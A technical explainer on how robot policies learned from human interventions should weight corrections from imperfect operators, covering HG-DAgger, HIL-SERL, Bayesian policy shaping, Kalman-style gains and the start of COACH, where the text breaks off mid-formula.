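# How strongly a learned policy should update on corrections from an imperfect human operator

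## How a human intervention becomes a change in the policy

Learning from interventions is a way of training robots and other automatic systems while they work. A person watches the system, takes over when it goes wrong and then hands control back. A training program uses what the person did to change how the system behaves next time. Researchers have tried this on self-driving cars, assembly work and small household jobs such as lifting the lid off a saucepan. The approach is appealing because the person can focus on the moments where the system fails, with little effort going to demonstrating what it already does well.

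The operator may be wrong, though. A new employee who grabs the controls can steer a machine into a worse position, and a policy trained as if every correction were right will reproduce the bad ones along with the good. How much a correction should count depends on who gave it and on other evidence about the right action.

### The parts of the system

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a USB plug and push it into a socket while a novice watches with one hand on a controller. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trained a real arm on almost exactly this task and has all the parts that matter here.

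The *state* is what the system observes at one moment, such as camera images, the position of the arm, and whether the gripper is open. An *action* is one short command, such as a small movement of the gripper. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps states to actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights, θ. Many policies assign probabilities to a range of actions around a preferred one, so the policy is written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s.

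The *operator* is the person with the controller, who need not be an expert. An *intervention* occurs when the operator takes control or stops the arm, and a *correction* is the action, or change of action, that the operator supplies during it. In HIL-SERL, the operator steers with a SpaceMouse, a 3D mouse, and the operator's action replaces the policy's. In *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022) instead used a gamepad whose input is added to the policy's action. The robot in that study acts 20 times a second, so a three-second intervention yields 60 corrections.

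*Reward* is a number that scores the result of the task. In HIL-SERL, a separate image classifier detects whether the plug is in, and the reward is positive if it is and zero otherwise. Because success is detected only at the end, the system also learns a *critic*, Q(s,a), which estimates the future reward after taking action a in state s.

A *buffer* stores past experience that the training program samples repeatedly. HIL-SERL has two buffers, one of which stores everything the robot does, whether the policy or the operator is controlling it. The other starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations and then receives the operator's corrections. A buffer like the second, which holds only human-supplied actions, is an *intervention buffer*.

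The *learning rate*, η, sets how far one training step moves the policy. At each step the program computes a loss L, a number that is high when the policy fits the training objective badly, and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Chisari and colleagues set η to 0.0003. A single step changes very little, and the behaviour shifts because the program takes thousands of them.

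### When the operator steps in, and what the operator does

If the novice takes control just as the plug nears the socket, the takeover is evidence that something had gone wrong by then, and the movement that follows is the novice's attempt to correct it. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) represents these with separate functions. A gate g gives the probability that the person intervenes given the recent history, and a human policy π_h gives the person's actions once in control.

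An operator's timing and corrective actions can fail separately. A novice may correctly notice that the plug has tilted, then tilt it further. Another may take over from an arm that was doing fine and steer it competently to where it was already going. *GAINS* (2026) therefore treats poor corrective actions and inconsistent timing as different faults, with fatigue and the high rate of control among the causes of inconsistent timing.

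An intervention also has two effects. It changes the present action, because the operator's command reaches the motors instead of the policy's, and it affects training. HIL-SERL stores the operator's action in both buffers, and *BEE* (2026) describes a correction that overrides the policy's action and is then copied into a second buffer. The first effect ends when the operator lets go of the controller, but most of the second comes later. An engineer need not give them equal strength, so an arm can yield immediately to a novice and still learn little from the novice's actions.

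### HG-DAgger, step by step

The simplest way to use a correction is to copy it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) set out to fix a weakness of copying in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Each action affects the next state, so one mistake can take a policy into states that no demonstration covered, where it errs again. A policy that errs with probability ε in the states a demonstrator visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. With a hundred steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that means up to ten mistakes, compared with an expected 0.1 if errors did not compound.

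Their algorithm, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), runs the policy, has an expert label every state it visited with the right action, adds the labels to one growing dataset and trains the next policy on all of it. This is too much labeling to ask of a person. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a 30-second task at 20 commands a second needs 600 labels. According to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the "expert" in DAgger was usually another algorithm.

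In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the human decides when to help, hence "human-gated". *HG-DAgger* calls the policy "the novice" and the person "the expert", but at the plug and socket those roles are reversed. Applied to the plug, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. The engineer collects demonstrations and trains a first policy to copy them.
2. The policy runs the arm, and the operator leaves it alone for as long as the state looks safe.
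3. When it no longer does, the operator takes over, steers the arm back to a good position and keeps sole control until handing it back.
4. At every time step of the takeover the program records a pair: what the policy's sensors observed, and what the operator did. It records nothing for training while the policy has control.
5. After a number of attempts the program adds the new pairs to the dataset, trains the next policy on the whole of it, and returns to step 2.

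"Copy" has an exact meaning here. For a policy that outputs one action per state, training looks for the weights that minimise the average squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D} \lVert \pi_\theta(s) - a \rVert^2$$

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on driving. They began with 10,000 recorded actions and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. On a real car weaving between simulated obstacles, the resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the policy trained on demonstrations alone had one collision and left the road six times. They warn that the test was too small to provide strong statistical evidence. *ReF-HIL* (2026) still uses the method as a comparison on real robots.

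### Where the method assumes an expert

Kelly and colleagues argue that their data is good because HG-DAgger gives the operator uninterrupted control. People steer badly when control keeps switching between them and a machine. HG-DAgger removes this source of error, but an operator with full control of the arm can still correct the robot wrongly if they don't know which way up a USB plug goes.

The loss above also makes no allowance for an imperfect operator. It weights every pair in D equally, whoever supplied it. Training uses no reward or critic, so nothing else in it can offset recorded actions that push too hard. Suppose that in one state three corrections move the plug 2 mm to the left and a fourth, mistaken, moves it 2 mm to the right. The action that minimises the squared distance is the mean, 1 mm to the left, which may miss the socket altogether. More expressive policies can represent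 several distinct actions for one state, but *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) shows such a model fitting tightly around each noisy label, so that the wrong movement remains a separate option.

The operator's timing has to be expert as well. Kelly and colleagues say in a footnote that their method does not suit domains where the human cannot quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react. They also use the takeovers to set a warning threshold. They train several networks at once, record how much the networks disagree (their "doubt") at each takeover, and average the last quarter of those readings. Any state with more doubt than this average counts as risky. An operator who habitually steps in late would probably raise the threshold, and Kelly and colleagues found that even a modest increase made dangerous regions register as safe.

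A third assumption is that the policy can observe what the human is reacting to. The human may react to something outside the cameras' view, and then even a correct intervention looks arbitrary in the recorded data.

Like HG-DAgger, most imitation algorithms expect optimal actions from the teacher, which even experts find hard to give (*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, 2021). People also make simple mistakes, such as pressing the wrong joystick button (*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, 2025).

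### How one wrong correction persists

A *locked-in mistake* is a wrong correction that still shapes the policy's behaviour after the operator has stopped making it. Without this lasting effect, a wrong correction would matter only for the current attempt. Training can lock in a mistake in three ways.

HG-DAgger never deletes data, so a bad correction from the first morning stays in the dataset for every later policy, and each round of training goes over it many times. In HIL-SERL, half of every training batch comes from the intervention buffer, which is usually much smaller than the other buffer, so a single correction is sampled far more often than a single moment of ordinary running. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) describes how, when the objective is a weighted form of imitation, the stored actions keep pulling the policy back towards them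 even after it has improved. Some corrections also become wrong as the policy changes. Li and colleagues point to those that give only a direction relative to what the policy was doing, such as "further left", which may be right when the operator gives it but is wrong once the arm does go further left.

**Generalisation.** The policy uses the same network weights in every state, so a training step that changes its action in one state also changes it in similar states. Engineers rely on this. Chisari and colleagues placed the objects randomly for every attempt, and their policies still succeeded, which they could not have done by memorising. But mistakes spread the same way good corrections do. If the novice twists the plug the wrong way with the socket at one angle, the arm may start to twist it the wrong way at neighbouring angles where nobody ever intervened. This is a serious problem during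 insertion, which is what Mandlekar and colleagues call a bottleneck, a stretch of the task where a small deviation from a precise sequence of actions causes failure.

Data collected after retraining can reinforce a mistaken correction. The arm now twists the plug unprompted, and the novice does not intervene because this is what they had asked for. Intervention Weighted Regression, the method of Mandlekar and colleagues, also stores these uncorrected actions and trains the policy to copy them, in equal proportion with the corrections. Chisari and colleagues' system marks every step as good until the operator presses a button to say otherwise. The data then contain the error both as a correction and as apparently approved behaviour.

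HG-DAgger only narrows this last route by discarding the robot's own actions, since the policy still determines which states come up for correction. Mandlekar and colleagues argue that discarding these actions also lets behaviour vary widely from one round to the next and produces new kinds of failure. On a simulated threading task with one operator, their method reached 87% success against 75% for HG-DAgger. Chisari and colleagues reply that storing everything relies on the operator always being able to correct what goes wrong. They added the button because behaviour the operator could not fix would otherwise "pollute the replay memory".

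*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) observes that when a robot updates in batches, an operator who notices a change in its behavior may not know which corrections produced it.

### Two errors, and what an engineer can adjust

A policy trained on an imperfect operator's corrections can learn a wrong correction or fail to learn a right one. The risk of learning a wrong correction depends heavily on the operator's *reliability*, meaning how often, or how closely, their corrections match the right ones. Failure to learn right corrections shows up as poor *responsiveness*, meaning the policy needs many of them before its behaviour changes.

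Discounting all of a novice's corrections equally does not separate the good ones from the bad. If seven in ten are right, halving the weight of all ten leaves that proportion unchanged and weakens the seven as much as the three. *OHP-RL* (2026) criticizes methods that allow for suboptimal operators by imitating them only partially, because this weakens the effect of the feedback on the policy.

Some evidence suggests that discarding correct corrections can harm learning more than keeping wrong ones. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that a system that replayed past corrections from a buffer learned more from simulated teachers who were wrong 20% of the time than it did without the buffer from teachers who were always right. Those mistakes were random, so they partly cancelled out. The result may not hold for a novice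 who misunderstands the task and therefore errs in the same direction every time.

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, describe both sides of the problem: mixing corrections indiscriminately with the robot's own experience makes learning slow, and pure imitation can cap how good the policy ever gets. Many recent systems therefore combine copying with a critic. In simplified form, the objective that Teegavarapu and colleagues use is

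$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\; -\; w\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_{\text{int}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

where D is the general buffer and D_int the intervention buffer. The first term rewards actions to which the critic gives a high value. The second rewards copying the operator, and w is the *imitation weight*. HG-DAgger amounts to the second term alone. HIL-SERL has the first, plus a term that encourages varied actions, so a correction there is never a target to copy; it influences the policy through what the critic learns from its outcome.

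That line shows most of the engineer's choices. The imitation weight can be one number or vary by state, and the critic can be more or less reliable. The contents of the two buffers, and how often the program samples from each, determine which corrections the averages include. The learning rate scales every step. The engineer can add a term that keeps the updated policy near the *prior policy*, the policy before training on interventions began, or a term that uses only the fact that the operator took over. The engineer can also choose which corrections enter D_int, while the arm still follows all of them.

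## Measuring how reliable the operator is

All of these settings depend on how good the corrections are, which an engineer seldom knows in advance. If a novice twists the plug the right way nine times in ten, the policy can copy the corrections closely, but at six in ten it probably shouldn't. A single score for the operator isn't enough, because good corrections can come at bad moments. A consistent operator may also be consistently wrong, and operators who learned from the same person may all make the same mistakes. So the engineer has to assess separately the quality of the corrective actions, their timing, whether an operator acts the same way in the same state, and whether different operators share mistakes.

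### How good the corrective actions are

Teegavarapu and colleagues asked eight people to supervise a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded time steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control. Because the tasks were simulated, the researchers could also train a strong reference policy for each one and score every human action against it. The score compares the number of steps n still needed to reach the goal after the human's action a with the number needed after the reference policy's action a*:

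$$\text{Subopt}(s,a) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

A score of 1 matches the reference policy, and a score of 2 means the task will take twice as long from that point. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and interventions averaged 3.16. An engineer who grades operators on demonstrations, which are easy to collect beforehand, will overrate their corrections. One likely reason for the gap is that demonstrators start from an easy position, while operators take over from whatever bad position the robot has reached. Because the score is a ratio, it exaggerates small mistakes near the goal. For example, an action that leaves six steps when two would have been enough scores 3.

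The researchers also scored whole interventions by how much closer they brought the robot to the goal per step. In 83.0% of them, the robot advanced more slowly than under the reference policy, and in 30.1% it ended up further from the goal than when the person took over. The corrections still carried some information, since the human's action was better than the one the robot had proposed in 51.8% to 69.9% of them.

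Some apparent errors are differences in strategy. By the end of training, the policies preferred different actions from the humans in the same states, although both succeeded about 70–80% of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a task often has several solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right, and an operator cannot see which one the policy is heading for. If corrections are scored against a single reference policy that grasps from the right, a grasp from the left will score poorly even if it would have worked. Anyone who reviews corrections by eye should likewise judge whether the correction would have worked, rather than whether they would have done the same.

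These participants were already familiar with teleoperation, and the arm and the goal started in the same place every time. A novice in a cluttered workshop may well do worse than 3.16, but we can't tell from the study by how much.

### When the operator steps in

In the same study, people tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, so a takeover doesn't necessarily mean that the last action was bad. A rule that predicted a takeover whenever progress stalled caught 61% of the real takeovers in held-out test data, compared with 45% for a rule based on how bad the current action was. But fewer than one in five of the takeovers the first rule predicted actually happened. People often let a stall continue without taking over, and much of their timing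 remains unexplained.

*GAINS* measured how much one person's timing varies when they watch the same failure repeatedly. The researchers collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 different tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames a second. For the less consistent operator, 39% differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. An arm that takes 20 commands a second would carry out more than 60 actions in that time, any of which might be mistaken for the one that prompted the takeover.

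Two people are a small sample, and marking a video differs from grabbing a controller. The test may make the operators look more reliable than they are, because by the fifth viewing they know that a failure is coming. It also measures only consistency, so an operator who marked the video two seconds too late on all five viewings would get a perfect result.

When people correct a robot depends on the robot as well as the person. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise 64 attempts by a robot arm to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. Half of them supervised a competent robot, which would have succeeded in 75% of attempts without help, and the other half supervised one that would have succeeded in 25%. The researchers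 also varied how *legible* the motion was, meaning how early an observer could guess where the arm was going.

People failed to step in 2.8% of the time when the competent robot was about to fail, and 11.3% of the time when the incompetent robot was. Wang and colleagues had expected the reverse, because they thought people would trust the competent robot and let its mistakes pass. People also pushed the competent robot away from a correct placement in 9.8% of the cases where it would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the incompetent robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Legibility had no significant effect on either kind of error, although with ten people in each condition the study could have missed one.

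An operator's error rates measured in the first week, when the policy is poor, may not hold a month later, when it has improved. The engineer should record missed and unnecessary corrections separately and measure them again as the policy changes. Operators' error rates can also change within a session. In one study, operators missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second.

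The figures also matter for systems that treat uncorrected behaviour as approved. With the incompetent robot, 48 of the 64 attempts were heading for failure. At a miss rate of 11.3%, the operator let about five of those through, along with nearly all of the 16 good ones, so roughly a quarter of the "approved" attempts were failures. The same calculation gives about 1% for the competent robot. Wang and colleagues report 4.1% for the incompetent robot and 7.1% for the competent one, and conclude that a lack of correction is weaker evidence of success when the robot is competent. This is hard to reconcile with their own error rates, which seem to suggest that the evidence is weaker when the robot fails more often.

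### Random error and systematic bias

Whether more corrections help depends on what kind of mistake the operator makes. *Random error* varies from one correction to the next, like a slip of the hand. *Systematic bias* pushes every correction the same way. Suppose a novice judges the socket's position from a camera mounted at an angle, and so always steers the plug 1 mm too far left on average, with a random scatter of 2 mm around that. If b is the bias, σ the scatter and n the number of independent corrections that training averages, the expected squared error of the average is

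$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The typical error is √5 mm, or about 2.2 mm, with one correction and about 1.1 mm with sixteen. No number of corrections will bring it below 1 mm, because averaging reduces only the scatter.

Replaying the same situation to one operator, as in *GAINS*, reveals the noise σ but not the bias b. Comparing that operator with others reveals the part of b that is specific to one person. It doesn't reveal bias they all share, such as the position error they would all make if they looked through the same badly mounted camera.

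### From repeated corrections to a probability

In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) derived an exact rule for how much several corrections should count together when a learner chooses between distinct actions, such as twisting the plug clockwise or anticlockwise. Their learner has a human teacher who labels its actions "right" or "wrong". One measure of the teacher's reliability is C, the probability that a label agrees with the best policy. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a teacher with C = 0.5 as random and uninformative and one with C = 1 as flawless.

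Suppose an action has received r votes for it and w votes against. If the action really is right, the chance of those votes is proportional to C^r (1−C)^w. If it is wrong, the chance is proportional to (1−C)^r C^w. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule divides one by the sum of the two, and everything cancels except the net count D = r − w:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{D}}{C^{D} + (1-C)^{D}}$$

Each net vote multiplies the odds by C/(1−C), which is 4 for an operator with C = 0.8 and 1.5 for one with C = 0.6. Three votes to none therefore change the odds as much as ten votes to seven.

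| Net votes D | C = 0.5 | C = 0.6 | C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.985 |

We would need eleven net votes from the weaker operator to be as sure as we are after three from the better one. An operator with C = 0.2 is as informative as one with C = 0.8 if the engineer knows the value of C, because the program can do the opposite of what the operator suggests.

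The policy need not start from even odds. If it has good grounds for twisting clockwise, and the chance that anticlockwise is right is only 10% before anyone intervenes, one anticlockwise correction at C = 0.8 raises that chance to 31%, and a second raises it to 64%. Griffith and colleagues similarly multiply the probabilities from human feedback by those the learner derives from its own rewards.

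Griffith and colleagues tested how much harm a wrong value of C does, using small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger and a simulated teacher whose true C was 0.8. When the program assumed 0.55, it learned barely faster than with no teacher. When it assumed 1.0, it learned faster than with the true value. They warn that an overestimate can still produce a bad policy, especially when feedback is rare, but they recommend erring slightly on the high side.

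That recommendation suits teachers who are mostly right. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, simulated teachers whose C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 and found that assuming a C of 0.8 for all of them severely impaired learning. More feedback doesn't make up for a low C. In the simulations of *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), more frequent advice barely improved results, and made them slightly worse when the advice was poor.

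All these teachers were programs. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that a later study validated the method with human trainers. However, a "right" or "wrong" label is simpler than a takeover, which may last several seconds and combine many movements.

### When the mistakes are shared

The formula treats every vote as independent evidence. Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the right answer and that noise garbles it on the way to the learner. This assumption fits a novice who presses the wrong button, but not one who has the wrong idea about USB plugs.

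Suppose three operators each have C = 0.8, and all three learned the job from the same faulty instruction sheet, so they are wrong in exactly the same states. Their three votes contain no more information than one. The formula gives a probability of 0.985 that the action is right, but the true probability is still 0.80, so the formula understates the risk of error by a factor of thirteen.

Partly shared mistakes are more realistic, and they can make an action less likely to be right as more operators vote for it. Suppose that in one state in ten everybody falls for the same trap, while elsewhere each operator errs independently one time in nine. Each operator's overall C is again 0.8. With two votes in favour and none against, the probability that the action is right rises to 0.86. It then falls with every further vote in favour, reaching 0.73 after ten unanimous votes, while the formula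 puts it above 0.99999. This happens because ten operators usually don't all agree outside a trap but always agree in one, so each further unanimous vote makes a trap more likely.

Corrections from a single takeover present the same problem. If the engineer counts each of the 60 corrections in a three-second takeover as a separate vote, the odds that even an operator with C = 0.6 is right appear to be over 30 billion to one. But all 60 came from one decision to twist the plug one way, so the engineer should count interventions, or perhaps the operator's choice at each distinct stage of an intervention, and never time steps. Even two separate interventions by the same person on the same morning are unlikely to be fully independent.

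### Estimating C without an expert at hand

The cheapest test is to bring the same state back several times, mixed in among others so that the operator doesn't just remember their last answer. If the operator chooses between two actions and their errors are independent, two answers will agree with probability

$$A = C^2 + (1-C)^2$$

An operator who agrees with themselves 68% of the time could have C = 0.8 or C = 0.2, because someone who is usually wrong can be just as consistent as someone who is usually right. An operator with a firm misconception agrees with themselves every time and so appears perfectly reliable. Repetition therefore detects little besides carelessness and fatigue.

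Comparing operators does better, and with three of them it can separate the strong from the weak even though nobody knows the right answers. If A₁₂ is the share of test states in which operators 1 and 2 choose the same action, and so on for the other pairs, then

$$(2C_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

Suppose operators 1 and 2 agree in 74% of states, 1 and 3 in 58%, and 2 and 3 in 56%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so C₁ is 0.9, assuming operator 1 is right more often than not. The same calculation gives 0.8 for operator 2 and 0.6 for operator 3. The result is sensitive to small errors in the counts. If operators 2 and 3 had agreed in 58% of states, C₁ would drop to about 0.85.

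A bigger difficulty is that the calculation assumes operators make mistakes independently. A shared misconception raises all the agreement rates and makes every operator look more reliable. Agreement also falls when operators use different strategies that work, so an operator who always grasps from the left will seem unreliable beside two who grasp from the right. The test states should therefore be ones where only one choice works.

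An occasional hour with an expert avoids both problems, provided that the expert judges whether each correction would have worked, but a small number of checks gives an imprecise estimate. If the expert approves 20 corrections out of 25, the estimate is 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.61 to 0.91. With three net votes for an action, the lower figure implies a 79% chance that the action is right, and the upper figure implies 99.9%. A hundred checks would roughly halve the width of the interval. The engineer should draw most of the cases at random to keep the estimate fair, and add a few where all the operators agreed, because comparing operators with each other can't reveal mistakes they all make.

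The results of the task can also stand in for the expert. Yamagata and colleagues estimate C while the system learns, by alternating between two steps. First, the program combines the votes with what the learner has found out from its own rewards, and computes the probability P that a given action is right. It then asks how often the teacher was right if that probability is correct. For h⁺ votes in favour and h⁻ against, the new estimate is

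$$C = \frac{P\,h^{+} + (1-P)\,h^{-}}{h^{+}+h^{-}}$$

With eight votes in favour, two against and P = 0.9, C is 0.74. The program uses this value to recompute P, repeats the two steps, and averages over the states the learner visits, giving more weight to those with more evidence. In a small Pac-Man game with eight simulated teachers, each commenting on about a fifth of the actions, all eight estimates converged to the true values, including those for teachers who were usually wrong.

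This is the only method here that can expose a shared misconception without an expert, because the rewards come from outside the group. It is less useful at the start, when the learner knows nothing and P depends almost entirely on the votes the program is trying to judge. Yamagata and colleagues also assume that teachers err independently, and their method needs a short list of possible states and actions. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the table of votes with a neural network that treats whether each labelled action was truly right as unknown. This brings the idea closer to use on robot arms, though they too tested it only in simulation.

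A single C per person also doesn't show where that person makes mistakes. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz based their REPaIR framework on the observation that feedback quality can depend on the state and the action, as when a teacher is confused about one part of a task. A novice might be right 95% of the time when carrying the plug to the socket and 50% when turning it to fit. If half of the corrections come from each stage, the average is about 0.73, which is too low for carrying and far too high for turning. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* (2021) describes an algorithm that estimates which state-action pairs receive incorrect feedback. CLEAR, the method in *Using Learning Curve Predictions to Learn from Incorrect Feedback*, uses rewards to filter out bad feedback, so the engineer doesn't need to know each teacher's skill before training starts.

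Finer estimates need more data, since 25 expert checks for each of four stages is already 100 checks. For the plug, it would make sense to keep two values of C per operator, one for carrying and one for turning, and to use most of the expert's time to check the turning, where one wrong correction is most likely to make the whole attempt fail.

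## Setting how far a single correction moves the policy

An engineer who knows how often a novice is right must still decide how far each correction should move the policy. Suppose the novice pushes the plug to a point 2 mm left of where the policy was taking it. After training, the policy could aim the full 2 mm further left, a few tenths of a millimetre further left, or exactly where it did before. The best choice depends on how accurate the novice is and how good the policy's aim already is. The same novice's correction is more useful to a policy that has never tried this socket than to one that has found it a thousand times.

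### The ideal step for one number

Treat the right sideways position of the plug as a single unknown number, x. The policy's current estimate is x̂, and its error has variance P, the average of the squared error. The operator's correction z has error variance R. Training moves the estimate part of the way towards the correction:

$$\hat{x}' = \hat{x} + K\,(z - \hat{x})$$

The factor K is the *gain*. At K = 0 the policy ignores the correction, and at K = 1 it adopts it whole. If the two errors are independent and neither leans to one side, the error variance after the update is

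$$(1-K)^2 P + K^2 R$$

A larger gain removes more of the policy's old error and lets in more of the operator's. Setting the derivative with respect to K to zero gives the best compromise:

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

This is the one-number case of the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining readings from sensors of different quality. If both errors are Gaussian, no other way of combining the two numbers has a smaller average squared error.

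Suppose the policy is typically 1 mm off, so P = 1 mm². An operator who is typically 0.5 mm off has R = 0.25 mm², so the gain is 0.8 and the 2 mm push moves the policy 1.6 mm. An operator who is typically 2 mm off has R = 4 mm², so the gain is 0.2 and the same push moves the policy 0.4 mm.

Trusting a poor operator too much does more damage than trusting a good one too little. If the engineer uses a gain of 0.8 for the operator with R = 4, the policy's error variance rises from 1 to 2.6, which is worse than making no update. If the engineer uses 0.2 for the operator with R = 0.25, the variance still falls to 0.65, though the right gain would have reduced it to 0.2. Any gain below twice the ideal improves the estimate on average. For distances, it's safer to err on the low side, although Griffith and colleagues advise erring slightly on the high side for choices between distinct actions.

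Unlike the reliability score from the previous section, the gain depends on how sure the policy already is. Richardson (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, separates three things that people call confidence: how seriously a learner takes an observation (K), how sure the learner already is (P), and how noisy the source is (R). For the same operator, with R = 4, the gain should be 0.5 when the policy's variance (P) is 4, but only 0.06 when it is 0.25.

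An engineer can estimate R from the expert checks described earlier, by having the expert measure how far off each correction was. P is harder to estimate. One option is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree, as HG-DAgger does. But networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong, in which case the estimate of P is too low and the policy updates too little on corrections it needs. The policy's errors and the operator's errors may also be correlated. If the operator steers using the same misaligned camera that supplies the policy's input, the correction contains less new information than the formula assumes.

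### Why later corrections count for less

Each correction makes the policy more certain, which lowers the gain for the next one. After an update at the ideal gain, the policy's variance falls to (1−K)P. With R = 4 it goes from 1 to 0.8, so the second correction has a gain of 0.8/4.8, or 0.17. If P₀ is the variance at the start, the gain for the n-th correction is

$$K_n = \frac{1}{n + R/P_0}$$

| Correction | R = 0.25 | R = 4 | R = 4, allowing for drift |
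|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 10th | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 50th | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

By the fiftieth correction, the good operator and the poor one move the policy by the same small amount. This is right if the socket never moves and the operator never changes, because fifty measurements should outweigh one. It works badly when a novice improves. Suppose the policy starts with a perfect aim, and a novice with an assumed R of 4 gives fifty corrections that are all 2 mm too far left, then notices the mistake and gives only accurate ones. The first fifty corrections leave the policy 1.85 mm off. Halving that error takes 54 accurate corrections, because the calculation gives early and late corrections equal weight.

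The remedy is to assume that the right answer may drift. Before each correction the program adds a little variance, Q, to P. The variance then stops falling once a correction removes exactly as much of it as the drift puts back, which happens when

$$P = \frac{Q + \sqrt{Q^2 + 4QR}}{2}$$

With Q = 0.1 and R = 4, P settles at 0.68 and the gain at about 0.15, the value in the last column of the table. After fifty wrong corrections, five correct ones now reduce the resulting error by more than half.

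This responsiveness makes the policy less accurate when the right position hasn't moved. A constant gain of 0.15 keeps passing on the operator's random errors, so the policy's aim typically wanders by 0.56 mm for as long as corrections continue. Without the drift term, the typical error would be 0.27 mm after fifty corrections and still falling. An engineer who knows when something changed, such as the gripper or the operator, can avoid most of the wandering by raising P once at that moment and letting it fall again.

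### A constant bias survives any gain

The derivation assumed that the operator's errors average to zero. A constant bias never averages out, so a novice who always aims 1 mm too far left will eventually pull the policy 1 mm too far left at any gain above zero. A small gain only delays this. At a steady gain of 0.2, ten corrections move the policy 89% of the way to the biased position.

Raising R to cover the bias doesn't solve this, because the program would still treat every correction as fresh evidence, and enough of them would win. The engineer has to represent the bias as one unknown quantity that all of an operator's corrections share. If its variance is B, the average of n corrections has error variance B + R/n, and the policy should move towards that average by a total of

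$$\frac{P}{P + B + R/n}$$

With P = 1, B = 1 and R = 4, the policy moves 17% of the way after one correction, 42% after ten and never more than 50%, however many corrections the novice gives. The limit also applies to a novice who happens to have no bias, so the policy moves at most half way even when the corrections are right. The only safe way to raise the limit is to find out more about the operator. If expert checks reduce B to 0.1, the limit rises to 91%.

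### From the gain to a learning rate

A neural network doesn't store x̂ as a number that a program can shift by 20%. The action moves a little with each training step, and the program replays the same correction many times. If one step closes a fraction k of the remaining distance, n steps close

$$1 - (1-k)^n$$

Suppose k is 0.001. It takes 223 steps to reach a gain of 0.2. If the program replays the correction a thousand times, the gain is 0.63, and after two thousand replays it is 0.86. Richardson accordingly treats the number of training steps as a measure of trust in its own right, and points out that when every example has the same learning rate, the number of copies in the dataset decides how much each one counts. A low learning rate therefore protects a policy from a bad correction only if the program also limits how often it repeats that correction. (The formula is approximate for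 a real network, where training on other examples pulls the action back.)

Applying the gain to the target is more robust. The program stores the blended action x̂ + K(z − x̂) instead of the operator's 2 mm correction. At a gain of 0.2, this target is 0.4 mm to the left of the policy's original aim, and further replays move the policy toward it but not past it. The program must compute the blend only once, when the correction arrives. If it recomputes the blend from the policy's latest action at every replay, the target keeps moving ahead of the policy, and the policy can move past 0.4 mm.

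### COACH: larger steps for consistent advice

Many engineers will have no good estimate of P or R. COACH ("Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans"), which Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar introduced in 2015, sets the step from the pattern of the advice alone. Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, describe how it works. The operator doesn't steer the machine but signals "more" or "less" while it runs, so each correction h is +1 or −1. Alongside the policy, the program trains a second model, H(s), to predict which signal the operator will give in state s. In a single state, a piece of advice changes the prediction by

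$$H \leftarrow H + \beta\,(h - H)$$

where β is the prediction model's own learning rate. The policy's action then moves in the direction h by a fixed distance e multiplied by

$$\alpha(s) = |H(s)| + c$$

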